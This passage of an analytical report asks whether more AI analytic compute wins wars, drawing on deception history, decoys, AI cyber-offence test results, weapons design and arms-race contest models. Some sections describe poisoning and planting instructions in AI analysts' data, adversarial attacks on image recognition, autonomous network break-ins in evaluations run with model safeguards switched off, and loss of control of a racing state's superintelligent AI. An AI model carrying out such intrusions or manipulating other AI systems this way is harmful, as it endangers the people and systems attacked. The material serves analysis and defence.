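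### Why more analysis of false data makes commanders overconfident

Averaging many estimates cancels the errors that differ from one analyst to the next, but not the error caused by planted evidence, which pushes every estimate the same way. Suppose an enemy with 50 divisions plants enough evidence to look like it has 75. Each AI analyst's estimate also has a random error of about 10 divisions, unrelated to the other analysts' errors, which is the best case for adding analysts. One analyst would typically be wrong by 27 divisions, and the average of 100 analysts would be wrong by 25. Because averaging would shrink the random error from ten divisions to one, the staff could wrongly tell their commander to expect 75 divisions, give or take one.

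Analysts can also count a single false report many times. Suppose a report is three times as likely to appear before an enemy attack in the north as before one in the south. A general who thought the two attacks equally likely should now put the chance of a northern attack at 75%. If ten AI analysts read the report, and software treats their conclusions as ten separate pieces of evidence, it will triple the odds ten times, to 59,049 to 1. If the enemy planted the report, and would have done so whether he meant to attack in the north or the south, the report is worthless and the chance is still 50%.

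A well-designed system could avoid the second mistake by tracing every claim back to its source, and AI could do this across far more documents than people can. It would still have trouble with an enemy who plants the same story in several sources that look independent.

### How often deception has worked

Barton Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969) covers 68 cases between 1914 and 1968 in which a war, campaign or major battle began with strategic surprise, strategic deception or both. Fifty cases had both, eleven had only surprise, and seven had only deception. Surprise therefore occurred in 50 of the 57 cases that involved deception.

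He also compared losses, adding smaller battles and some operations with neither surprise nor deception. The table leaves out the most extreme tenth of cases, which included mass surrenders.

| Type of operation | Cases | Enemy casualties for each of the initiator's own |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise with deception | 59 | 6.3 |
| Surprise without deception | 20 | 2.0 |
| Deception without surprise | 5 | 1.3 |
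| Neither | 40 | 1.1 |

In the wars after 1918, attackers who achieved surprise lost 4 of 67 operations, while attackers without it lost 20 of 34. The opposing forces were often nearly equal in both groups. Dupuy's multipliers for surprise also imply a large but brief effect.

Whaley's method probably exaggerates these differences. He chose the operations without surprise as examples rather than at random. In his introduction to the 2007 reprint, he explains that whenever a source reported surprise, he looked closely for deception, and that he treated lopsided casualties as a clue that one or both had occurred. This made him more likely to find the three together. His list also can't show how common deception is, because it includes only cases that involved surprise or deception. Skeffington, in *Military Deception in Focus*, drew a random sample of 40 historical battles and found deception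 in 30–53% of them, compared with earlier estimates of more than 80%.

Whaley found that the victims had some more or less specific warning in every case he studied, but they had often received false warnings too. This weakens the argument that AI analysts would prevent surprise by picking out evidence that had already arrived. At least one false alert came before 17 of 102 operations that achieved surprise, compared with 3 of 61 that didn't. In at least five of the 17, some of the "false" warnings had been true when the informant sent them, but the attacker then postponed. Hans Oster, a German officer, leaked the dates of Hitler's planned attack in the west to the Dutch, and the repeated postponements made him look unreliable just before his final, correct warning. An AI system that rated informants by their record would have marked him down as well.

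Whaley thought that intelligence analysis was improving much faster than the means of keeping secrets, but he expected attackers to respond by using more deception. His cases fit that expectation. Among the land operations he studied, the share that achieved surprise rose from 48% in the First World War to 68% in the Second, while the share that used deception rose from 26% to 60%. The samples aren't random, so these numbers are weak evidence of a trend, but they don't support the idea that better analysis makes surprise rarer.

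### The Normandy landings

Before the Allies landed in Normandy on 6 June 1944, they spent months persuading the Germans that the main attack would come across the narrowest part of the Channel, near Calais. They invented an army group in south-east England, put General George Patton in command of it, and gave it dummy landing craft and fake radio traffic. British intelligence controlled the German spies in Britain and had them confirm the story. Allied codebreakers could read enough German messages to check that the Germans believed it.

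The plan worked partly because it reinforced many German commanders' belief that the Allies would attack near Calais, the shortest route to Germany. American deception planners use the name Magruder's principle, after a Confederate general, for the idea that reinforcing an enemy's belief is easier than changing it. German intelligence also overestimated the number of Allied divisions in Britain by half or more, which made a second landing seem plausible even after the first. Three days after the landings, the double agent known as Garbo reported that Normandy was a diversion, and the Germans kept strong forces near Calais for weeks.

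Whaley's count of divisions gives an idea of how thinly Germany had spread its army by then.

| Theatre, 6 June 1944 | German divisions |
|---|---|
| Eastern front | 165 |
| France and the rest of the west | 59 |
| Balkans | 28 |
| Italy | 26 |
| Norway and Denmark | 18 |

No Allied divisions faced the 46 German divisions in the Balkans, Norway and Denmark. Whaley couldn't tell whether the British had encouraged Hitler's fear of a Balkan landing, but files released since then show that they had, as part of a wider deception plan that included a feigned threat to Norway. Deception doesn't explain all 46 divisions, because Germany also had to hold down occupied countries and fight partisans. Some historians think Germany would have kept a large force at Calais even without the deception.

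German analysts had few ways to check the Allies' false story, since Allied fighters made it hard for German aircraft to photograph southern England. If Germany had employed a thousand more analysts, they would have read more reports that the Allies had planted. A few more successful reconnaissance flights could have helped more, though the Allies had also set out dummy landing craft to deceive German aircrews.

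### Surprise on a transparent battlefield

Admiral Bill Owens, a senior American officer of the 1990s, predicted that US commanders would soon see "everything of military significance in the combat zone". Geist and Blumenthal's *Military Deception* (2019) quotes his prediction as one that had failed for two decades. Small drones and commercial satellites have since made it much more plausible, especially at the front in Ukraine. Toroi's *Dissecting Deception Operations* (2024) argues that armies must concentrate on concealing their intentions because they now find it harder to conceal their forces.

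The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 succeeded against an opponent with far better sensors. Hamas fighters used drones to disable cameras and remote-controlled guns on the border fence, broke through in many places, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. The New York Times later reported that Israeli intelligence had obtained a detailed plan for such an attack more than a year earlier, but officers thought it was beyond Hamas's ability. In July 2023 an analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, but a superior dismissed her concern. Hamas had also stayed out of two rounds of fighting between Israel and another armed group, Islamic Jihad, and its restraint supported the Israeli belief that Hamas didn't want a war.

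Bayes' rule, the method behind the decoy calculation, shows why such a belief matters. Hours before the attack, Israeli analysts noticed that people in Gaza had activated a number of Israeli SIM cards. If such signs are ten times as likely before an attack as before an exercise, an officer who had put the chance of an attack at 10% should raise it to 53%, but one who had put it at 1% should raise it to only 9%. An enemy persuaded that you are peaceful should therefore give less weight to all later warnings, however many analysts produce them.

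According to the same newspaper, Israeli signals intelligence had stopped listening to Hamas fighters' handheld radios about a year before the attack because it seemed a waste of effort. AI analysts could have listened to all of them with little effort, which might have helped. But someone would still have had to believe the results, and a system trained on earlier Hamas exercises would have learned that exercises end without an attack.

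Ukraine's invasion of Russia's Kursk region on 6 August 2024 surprised an army that was watching the border with drones. Ryan and Singer say that Ukraine had encouraged both Russia and its own allies to think it couldn't mount a large offensive. Many soldiers learned the target only a few days ahead. Russia could see troops arriving in the neighbouring Sumy region, but Ukraine also had reason to expect a Russian attack there, and troops gathering to defend a border look much like troops preparing to cross it. Documents that Russian troops left behind, reported by the Guardian, show that officers had warned for months of an attack towards the town of Sudzha.

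Ukraine's commander said his troops had taken about 1,000 square kilometres within a week, but Russia recovered nearly all of it by the spring of 2025. The war that followed the October attack left Hamas badly weakened. In both cases, deception let the weaker side start a battle on good terms but didn't give it a decisive advantage.

Both cases show that an army can see its enemy preparing and still misread what it sees, which fits Heuer's view that more data helps less with judging intentions than with counting. They don't disprove the idea of a transparent battlefield, because both attacks began where the defender had few troops ready to fight, unlike the heavily defended front in eastern Ukraine.

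### Why AI may help the hiders more

Edward Geist and Marjory Blumenthal, then both at RAND, argued in 2019 that most people were wrong to expect information technology to favour the side that searches. They reasoned that a military trying to hide something has complete records of how its own forces look, move and communicate, and can use them to work out what an enemy's sensors will pick up. The enemy has to build its detection software from noisy, incomplete and possibly false observations.

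Machine learning could help a military exploit this imbalance. Geist and Blumenthal give the example of generative adversarial networks, in which one program makes fakes, another tries to detect them, and each improves by competing with the other. These networks became known for making photographs of people who don't exist, but a military could use them to imitate the sensor readings of a missile launcher or a headquarters. Generative AI has become much more capable since 2019, so making the fakes is now probably the easier part.

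A military could also try to confuse an enemy rather than make it believe something false. Geist and Blumenthal describe a computer-generated picture that looks like a room at first glance but contains no recognisable object. They suggest that an army could use decoys, fake signals and carefully arranged real equipment to produce a battlefield that makes no sense to people or software. They call a system that plans this automatically a "fog of war machine". They note that deception has traditionally been rather amateurish and that armies have been reluctant to spend resources on it, partly because a deception that the enemy sees through can be worse than none. Software that plans deception systematically could change that.

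They also doubt that combining sensors will solve the searchers' problem. The software has to match many partial observations from different sensors to many moving targets, and the exact calculation is so hard that it has to use approximations. The approximations work fairly well when there is little noise or clutter but quickly get worse in harder conditions. If the software's assumptions are wrong, they argue, even a superintelligent AI would reach wrong conclusions. Their account of the technology is seven years old, and current systems are probably much better at matching observations to targets, but the point about wrong assumptions doesn't depend on how good the software is.

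Geist developed the argument in a 2023 book on nuclear weapons, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*. He also co-wrote RAND's January 2026 report on AI and future warfare (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026), which includes deception among its recommended uses of AI but calls its assessment preliminary. *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) reports that some American officials share the concern. They think the information environment is already much less transparent than it used to be and that AI will make it worse.

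In *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, the Australian analyst Peter Layton (2021) expected AI's main uses in combat to be "find and fool", because AI finds objects in cluttered scenes faster and better than people do but is also easier to trick.

### Why the finders may still win

The decoy calculation looks better for the searcher if he has several independent sensors. Suppose a camera triples the odds that an object is a launcher rather than a decoy, and a radar and a radio receiver each do the same. Together they multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Each additional sensor like these would cancel a tripling in the number of decoys. If decoys cost $20,000 each, going from 900 to 2,700 costs $36 million and going from 2,700 to 8,100 costs $108 million, while the searcher adds only one sensor each time. Under a similar rule, named after R. V. Jones, a British scientist who worked on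 wartime deception, deception gets harder as the victim's sources of information multiply. Ryan and Singer, who quote the rule, add its other half, that the more of those sources the deceiver controls, the more likely the victim is to believe him.

A deceiver can respond by making decoys that also give off heat, reflect radar and transmit, but each addition makes them more expensive. The decoys also have to stay convincing over time. Real launchers need fuel, crews and maintenance, and they leave tracks when they move. If no lorry has visited an object in a month, it is probably a decoy. To prevent this, the enemy has to send real lorries and people to look after fake weapons, which leaves fewer for the real ones. Checking months of pictures of every suspicious object is tedious, and human analysts rarely have time for it, so this is one of the better uses for a large number of AI analysts.

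AI can also look for flaws in fakes. Geist and Blumenthal doubt that this will work well, because a detector needs genuine examples to learn from and an enemy can spoil those examples by adding artificial oddities to his real signals. But physical decoys are harder to fix than software, and decoys of the same design share their flaws, just as copies of an AI model share their errors. If a factory has made 900 decoys with the same unnatural seam, one analyst who notices the seam can expose them all, and the searcher can send new detection software to every sensor within hours.

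*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, another RAND study, by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, tested a different threat, patterns designed to make image-recognition software overlook an object. It started with a simple model that classified 73% of ordinary test images correctly. An attacker who knew everything about the model cut that to 8%, and one who had to guess its design and training data still cut it to 18%. These attacks altered the digital images directly, which an enemy could hardly do to a satellite's images.

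Zhang and colleagues concluded that such attacks pose less risk to the US military in the physical world than academic research implies. Attackers need to know a lot about the other side's software, and they often have cheaper and more effective ways to hide, such as ordinary camouflage. Combining several kinds of sensor reduces the risk further. The study covered only hiding and left decoys for later work, so it answers only part of Geist's argument.

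Whether the searcher or the deceiver wins probably depends on the target. A factory or an airfield can't move, and an enemy can't easily fake one that has appeared in satellite images for years, so the searcher should usually win. The owner of a small mobile launcher has far more ways to deceive. In either case, the searcher's advantage comes mostly from observing the target in new ways, and more computing helps the searcher use those observations.

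### Attacks on the AI analysts

An enemy can also target the analysts' systems instead of the scene they observe. Scale AI warns of poisoned training data and planted instructions, and an enemy might also alter the records that a working system consults. Probasco (2026) argues in *The Data Is the Target* that as AI analysis of large amounts of data grows, corrupting that data becomes a possible military strategy. The strike on the school in Minab involved no enemy tampering, but it shows how much damage one wrong database entry can do.

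Deception becomes more rewarding as a military relies on more copies of the same model. If 1,000 human analysts read a misleading document, some will probably be suspicious, but a document that fools one copy of a model is likely to fool most of the others. An enemy can therefore cause hundreds of wrong answers with the effort of causing one. A military can protect itself by using different models, tracking where its data come from and having people check samples of the output. Using several models means paying to develop and test them all, and some will be weaker than the best one.

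An enemy can also make the AI analysts useless without changing what they conclude about any real target. Zhang and colleagues point out that if people must confirm each detection, enough decoys will use up their time until the military has to ignore the AI system. More analytic compute makes this worse if it speeds up flagging but not checking. Suppose a system flags 180 objects a day, half of them decoys, and the staff can check 120. If extra compute lets it search twice the area with the same mix of objects, it will flag 360 a day, but the staff will still check only 120 and find about 60 real ones. The extra compute would be better used to rule out decoys before anybody sees them.

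The value of more analysis also depends on how quickly a military can notice and fix a deceived AI system. Zhang and colleagues compare the problem to the contest between radar and jamming in the Second World War, when each side repeatedly defeated the other's equipment and benefited from noticing quickly that its own had stopped working. They estimate that a military would need days to weeks to develop a fix, but only hours to distribute it as software. They could not estimate how long it would take to notice the deception, because that depends on luck, automatic warnings and how often people spot-check the results. In the meantime, every additional copy of the AI analyst would make the same mistake.

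## Cyber operations and weapons research, where analysis acts more directly

If a lead in computing can be decisive anywhere, it should be in *cyber operations*, which are attacks on an enemy's computers, and in weapons research. Finding an enemy's launcher achieves nothing until somebody fires at it, and the launcher may turn out to be a decoy. In a cyber operation, by contrast, working out how to get into a network is most of the attack, and no gun or aircraft has to follow. In weapons research, the analysis produces a design that could make every later strike more effective.

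Cyber attackers also know at once when they have gotten into a network, whereas a planning staff can't easily tell which of 1,000 plans would work in a real war.

### Results on a simulated network

The best recent evidence comes from the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI, had three OpenAI models try to break into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it has built. Unlike its earlier networks, Zero Energy had no planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

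| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The models worked without human help. No model had completed one of the institute's easier networks until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

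Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways in which the test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the safeguards that limit the public versions of the models. The network had automated defences but no security team to watch and respond, so the test can't show whether the models would have escaped notice. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, although they had no passwords. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users. The institute still regards the results as a minimum, because they show only what the models did in one environment.

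Twelve successes are also too few to establish that the model always succeeds. A model with a 78% success rate would succeed 12 times out of 12 about 5% of the time. On a separate set of 226 challenges using real systems, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The newer model solved about two and a half times as many but still failed on most of them.

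### Whether more compute means more break-ins

Repeated attempts make up for a low success rate. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time, as Mythos Preview's did on the easier network, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. A hundred attempts would raise that by less than three percentage points. Against real defenders, later attempts would be harder because early failures would put the defenders on guard.

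An attacker that spreads more compute over more networks should get proportionally more successes. If an average break-in cost $168, $1 million would pay for about 5,950, and a rival with a seventh of the money could pay for 850. The richer side benefits from its extra money only if it has more than 850 networks worth attacking and the same methods work on them. A military with only 200 important targets would do equally well with either budget.

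Model quality matters more than budget in these results. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though Thesis9 notes the institute's caution that it might have succeeded with more time or tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra also did the job at about 40% of its predecessor's cost. A country with the newer model would therefore get as much from its chips as a country with the older model and two and a half times as many chips.

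Anthropic's Mythos shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a better model from that of a bigger budget. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first gave only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. The review separates finding a flaw in a program from building a working attack that uses it. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 at building attacks, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

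The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, so the rise may partly reflect how much more they searched. In curl, which is widely used and heavily audited, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Earlier AI tools had already searched curl, and its lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better. This fits the search formula, in which the first thorough search finds most of what a searcher can recognise. More compute helps a great deal with software that nobody has examined properly, probably including much of what armies and power companies use, but much less with the best-defended systems.

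### Defenders with the same models

Defenders can run these models too, and they can search their own software first. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find a random half. Once the defender fixes the 50 it found, about 25 of the attacker's 50 will still work. If both sides use copies of the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the attacker may have almost none left to use. The shared errors that make a thousand AI analysts little better than ten in intelligence work help a defender who finds and fixes flaws first.

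Software makers have been fixing flaws on a large scale. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said big suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and the Linux project had fixed more than 1,000 in a month. The AI Security Institute used several models to search a copy of its own research platform for two weeks, and found and fixed a fault that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

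However, a repair protects nobody until organisations install it, and many are slow to do so. In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI, but none exploited a new weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency's Dave Chismon thinks attackers can use AI more freely than defenders (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little by breaking something, but a defender who lets an AI agent change a working system may accidentally shut it down. The warship captain who postponed a software update off Yemen had to weigh a similar risk.

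Researchers disagree about whether AI will favour cyber attackers or defenders overall. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that it will favour attackers at first and defenders in the long run, and gives the example of the AI company Hugging Face, which used AI agents to help detect intruders almost at once. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, considered how AI would change each, and concluded that no single answer fits the whole field. RAND's January 2026 report also covers this contest, and the MIT Security Studies Program summary stresses cyber resilience, the ability to keep working during an attack and recover afterwards, which is sensible for a military that expects some attacks to succeed whichever side AI favours.

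The tests so far can't settle the question, because they mostly run models against networks that nobody is defending. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to the tests. A test that gave both sides the same model but unequal computing budgets would be even more useful for judging Krishnan's claim.

A lead in attacking may not last long either. *Open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, are usually four to six months behind the best ones, according to Chen's (2026) report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题”*. The NCSC therefore expects open-weight models to have similar hacking ability in 2027. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports a lag of about seven months on the institute's older network. It also reports that a fixed-length test run cost about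 $85 with one of Anthropic's models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### Cyber attacks in past wars

No publicly known cyber attack has decided a war. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, reportedly an American and Israeli project, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut off the electricity of about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours. About an hour before its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian army used, but the army still held Kyiv. In *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (2022), Nadiya Kostyuk and Erik Gartzke argue that cyber operations played a small role in the invasion because they are good for gathering information and influencing opinion,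 whereas armies are needed to take territory.

This history comes from a time when skilled hackers were scarce, and that may be about to change. In the RAND paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that cyber attacks have rarely had broad and lasting effects because attackers couldn't confidently predict the results, were constrained by secrecy rules, and had too few experts to mount sophisticated attacks in large numbers. He expects AI agents to expand what cyber operations can achieve, mainly by removing the shortage of experts.

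A rough calculation shows what he might have in mind. Suppose a country wants to keep 1,000 enemy networks out of action, and each network recovers after three days. The country would need about 333 new break-ins a day. If each took a person 20 hours, which is the institute's estimate for its older and easier network, the campaign would occupy more than 800 experts working eight hours every day. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median time and cost, the same campaign would need about 214 agents running at once and cost $56,000 a day. A large military could afford even a hundred times that.

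The calculation assumes that the enemy's defences never improve, although every break-in would show the victims what to repair. It is also better evidence that attacks are cheap than that they give a decisive lead, because dozens of countries could afford $56,000 a day. Nor does it address Sulmeyer's problem of predicting the effects. An attacker may know that it can shut down a railway's computers without knowing whether the trains will stop, or whether the enemy will then give up. In the Iran war, months of air strikes and a blockade had not produced a settlement, and it is hard to see why switching off computers would hurt a government more.

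### Faster weapons design

Analysis takes more steps to produce a military effect in weapons research than in cyber operations, but the resulting advantage could be larger. Whether a lead in AI compounds, as Krishnan expects, depends on how much of the time spent developing each generation of weapons goes into design.

If one country needs *a* years to bring a new generation of a weapon into service and its rival needs *b* years, the faster country gets one generation ahead after *ab*/(*b* − *a*) years. The table uses invented but plausible schedules for a fighter aircraft and a cheap drone, with AI making the design stage ten times faster and the other stages unchanged.

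| | Fighter aircraft | Cheap drone |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 3 years | 6 months |
| Testing | 4 years | 2 months |
| Setting up production | 3 years | 2 months |
| Training the users | 2 years | 2 months |
| Total | 12 years | 12 months |
| Total with AI design | 9.3 years | 6.6 months |
| Time to get one generation ahead | 41 years | 15 months |

Even instant design would save only three of the fighter's twelve years. Faster design helps much more with the drone, but cheap weapons are also easier to copy. SpektreWorks modelled its attack drone on one from Iran, which has very little computing power.

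Real programmes overlap these stages, and AI could shorten some of the others. Simulation already replaces part of the testing. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for its 767 airliner but only about 11 for the 787, because computers had ruled out many of the weaker ones. But the first 787 reached its customer more than three years late, largely because of supplier and assembly problems. After the United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992, its laboratories used supercomputers to check that ageing warheads would still work, and in January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install its reasoning models on one of the supercomputers at Los Alamos. The laboratories could rely on simulation partly because they had data from more than 1,000 earlier explosions, which a new kind of weapon would not have.

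Complicated weapons still need a great deal of physical testing. Test pilots flew the F-35 more than 9,200 times between 2006 and 2018 to complete its development. In 2021 General John Hyten, then the second most senior American military officer, said that the United States had conducted nine hypersonic missile tests in five years, while China had conducted hundreds. More computing would have helped engineers learn more from nine tests, but not everything they could have learned from hundreds.

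Companies can now build prototypes quickly. In April 2024 the US Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril to build robotic fighters, and both companies' aircraft flew within 18 months. The Air Force then still had to test weapons on them, find factories to make them in quantity and work out how pilots should fight alongside them. The Replicator programme ran into trouble at this stage, and the shortage of munitions in the wars in Ukraine and Iran is also a production problem.

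### Wonder weapons

AI could still produce one weapon so powerful that the usual delays hardly matter. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND put such "wonder weapons" first among the dangers they describe in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). Their example is an AI so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's computers that one strike could destroy the enemy's ability to retaliate with cyber attacks. They also point out that new technology has rarely had such an immediate effect, and that how well institutions adopt a technology has usually mattered more than who invented it.

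A cyber weapon is a good example because software needs no factory and, once written, can be copied at almost no cost. But it is harder to test than a physical weapon, since an attacker can't rehearse on the enemy's real networks without risking discovery. It also has to disable nearly all of the enemy's means of retaliation at once. If the enemy can retaliate through any of ten separate systems, and the attack has an independent 95% chance of disabling each one, it disables all ten only about 60% of the time. Few leaders would start a war on those odds, especially against an enemy who also has nuclear missiles on submarines.

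The atomic bomb is the clearest historical case of a wonder weapon, and it was mainly a feat of production. About 4% of the Manhattan Project's money went to the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bomb, and more than 80% went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made the uranium and plutonium. If a computer had designed the bomb overnight, the Americans would still have had to wait for the plants, and a rival with the same design but no plants would have had no bomb.

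The United States then had a monopoly for four years. The bomb helped end the war with Japan, although historians disagree about how much the Soviet attack on Japanese forces that week contributed. But in 1948, when the Americans had about 50 bombs and the Soviet Union had none, Stalin blockaded West Berlin, and the Western Allies supplied the city by air for almost a year until he lifted the blockade.

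Cyber operations and weapons research both depend on the first two of the claim's four steps, because compute has to produce capable AI analysts and their work has to be good. Results in cyber operations depend so heavily on the model that the number of copies is a poor guide to success. But a successful break-in replaces most of the third step, in which better judgement becomes combat power. Weapons research only delays that step until factories can build the new weapons and troops have trained to use them. Both still require the fourth step, from combat power to victory, and the Berlin blockade shows that even a monopoly on the atomic bomb didn't guarantee victory.

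## What diminishing returns and deception imply for an AI arms race

Governments can evidently race for an advantage that wouldn't settle a war. The American monopoly on atomic bombs didn't prevent Stalin's blockade of Berlin, which he lifted three months before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Both countries still spent the next four decades building more bombs. How hard the United States and China compete over analytic compute will depend on how much each thinks a lead is worth, which may be much more than its real value.

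### How far a lead decides the result

The economist Gordon Tullock, who was interested in lobbying, proposed a formula for contests in which spending more improves the odds without guaranteeing a win. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, extended the idea to war. If one country puts effort *x* into a contest and its rival puts in *y*, the first country's chance of winning is

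*x*ᵐ/(*x*ᵐ + *y*ᵐ)

Economists call this a *contest function*. The exponent *m* measures how far a lead in effort decides the result. If *m* were 0, each side would have an even chance whatever it spent, and if *m* were infinite, the side that spent more would always win. Hirshleifer notes that the Lanchester equations assume the latter.

| *m* | Chance of winning with 10% more effort | With 3 times the effort | With 7 times the effort |
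|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 63% | 73% |
| 1 | 52% | 75% | 88% |
| 3 | 57% | 96% | 99.7% |

The Hex programs described earlier fit *m* = 1, since a player with twice the compute won about two thirds of the games. A war has many more steps between the computing and the result, and diminishing returns at any of them lower *m*. Suppose the quality of a country's analysis grows as the square root of its compute, and its chance of winning depends on that quality according to the formula with *m* = 3. Replacing *x* and *y* by their square roots halves the exponent to 1.5, so a country with three times its rival's compute wins 84% of the time, compared with 96% if quality grew in proportion to compute.

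Nobody knows the value of *m* for analytic compute. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya discuss how hard it is to estimate contest functions in general, and this one is harder than most because no two countries with similar forces but very unequal AI have fought each other.

### How belief in a decisive lead raises spending

Let *V* be the value of winning rather than losing, in dollars. A country that wants the best return chooses *x* to make this as large as possible:

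*Vx*ᵐ/(*x*ᵐ + *y*ᵐ) − *x*

It should keep spending until the last dollar buys exactly one dollar's worth of extra chance. Differentiating with respect to *x* gives the condition

*mVx*ᵐ⁻¹*y*ᵐ/(*x*ᵐ + *y*ᵐ)² = 1

Two equal rivals will spend the same amount, so *y* = *x*, and the left side shrinks to *mV*/(4*x*). Each country therefore spends *mV*/4.

For a prize worth $400 billion, each country spends $50 billion if *m* is 0.5, $100 billion if it is 1 and $200 billion if it is 2. Each has a 50% chance of winning in all three cases, so both would be better off if they could agree to spend less. Above *m* = 2 the formula no longer holds, because each country would be spending more than its 50% chance of the prize is worth. No fixed level of spending is then stable, so each country does best to vary its spending unpredictably. On average, the two together spend as much as the prize is worth.

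A government can act only on its estimate of *m*. If two governments both believe that *m* is 2 when it is really 0.5, each spends $200 billion instead of $50 billion, and neither gains anything from the extra spending.

The race is much smaller if only one government overestimates *m*. Suppose one thinks *m* is 2, the other correctly thinks it is 0.5, and each can see what the other spends. The first settles at about $109 billion and the second at about $48 billion. The first government's real chance of winning rises from 50% to 60%, a gain worth $40 billion, but it spends $59 billion more than it would if both knew the true value of *m*.

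Public claims about decisive advantage can therefore do harm even if they are wrong. When the White House promises a decisive AI advantage, as it did in its 2026 memorandum, it may convince officials in Beijing that a lead in AI is very valuable, and they may try harder to get one.

### Whether diminishing returns calm a race

Halving *m* in the formula halves each side's spending, so diminishing returns should make the race cheaper. A lead is also worth less if it won't last, and followers in AI have been catching up for a small fraction of what the leaders spent.

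*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives some support to this view. It models three companies that race to build AI better than top human scientists and share the risk of a catastrophe. The model assumes that they take 18 months if they race, and it implies that they would take 69 months under a common limit on research. Competition for commercial leadership accounts for much of the difference, although how much depends on the assumed risk and on the order in which Gan removes the causes of racing. In the model, if every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the 69-month pace.

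Gan adds that real companies publish late and keep some findings private. Two armies with identical methods would also still compete over chips. The model fits companies better than countries, but it illustrates how a race can slow when nobody can stay ahead.

Diminishing returns can shrink a race in Tullock's formula but can't end it. If neither side spends anything, each has a 50% chance, and the first to spend a single dollar raises its chance to 100%. Hirshleifer thought this unrealistic for many conflicts and offered a formula based on the difference between the two efforts:

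1/(1 + e^(*k*(*y* − *x*)))

Here *k* takes the place of *m*. An extra dollar now raises a country's chance of winning by at most *k*/4, so if *kV* is 4 or less, neither side gains by starting to spend. Hirshleifer thought the difference formula suited wars in which the losing side has refuges and information is imperfect. So if an enemy can hide well, a lead may be so hard to use that neither side builds one.

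The main objection comes from the same formula, in which extra effort counts most when the two sides are about equal. A small addition can then make the weaker side the stronger one. This also happens in Tullock's formula when *m* is high. At *m* = 3, going from 10% behind a rival to 10% ahead raises a country's chance of winning from 42% to 57%. So two nearly equal countries can have strong reasons to race, even though a country far ahead would gain almost nothing from more compute.

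A country far behind may also have more reason to spend than the leader. Suppose the leader has seven units of compute, the laggard has one, and *m* = 1. To double its compute, the leader would have to buy seven more units, which would raise its chance of winning from 88% to 93%. The laggard would have to buy only one, which would raise its chance from 13% to 22%. Cheap catching up lowers the value of a lead but also gives the side behind a better return on its money.

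Fear of a threshold could matter more than any of this. Suppose a government thinks there is a 2% chance that its rival's AI will suddenly become able to disable its means of retaliation, and that being at the rival's mercy would cost it $20 trillion. It should be willing to pay up to $400 billion to remove that risk, even if each ordinary increase in compute is worth little. Past diminishing returns wouldn't reassure it, because returns could jump at a threshold.

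### Laggards and leaders

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, examine how the size of a lead affects the decision to race. In their model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all economically relevant mental work) or pause. Racing improves a state's odds of winning, but a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which harms both states.

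Suppose the two are evenly matched, the loser gets nothing, and there is little uncertainty about who would win. The paper's formulas then give these results:

| Harm from losing control, compared with the benefit of winning safely | What the two states do |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 times as large | Both race |
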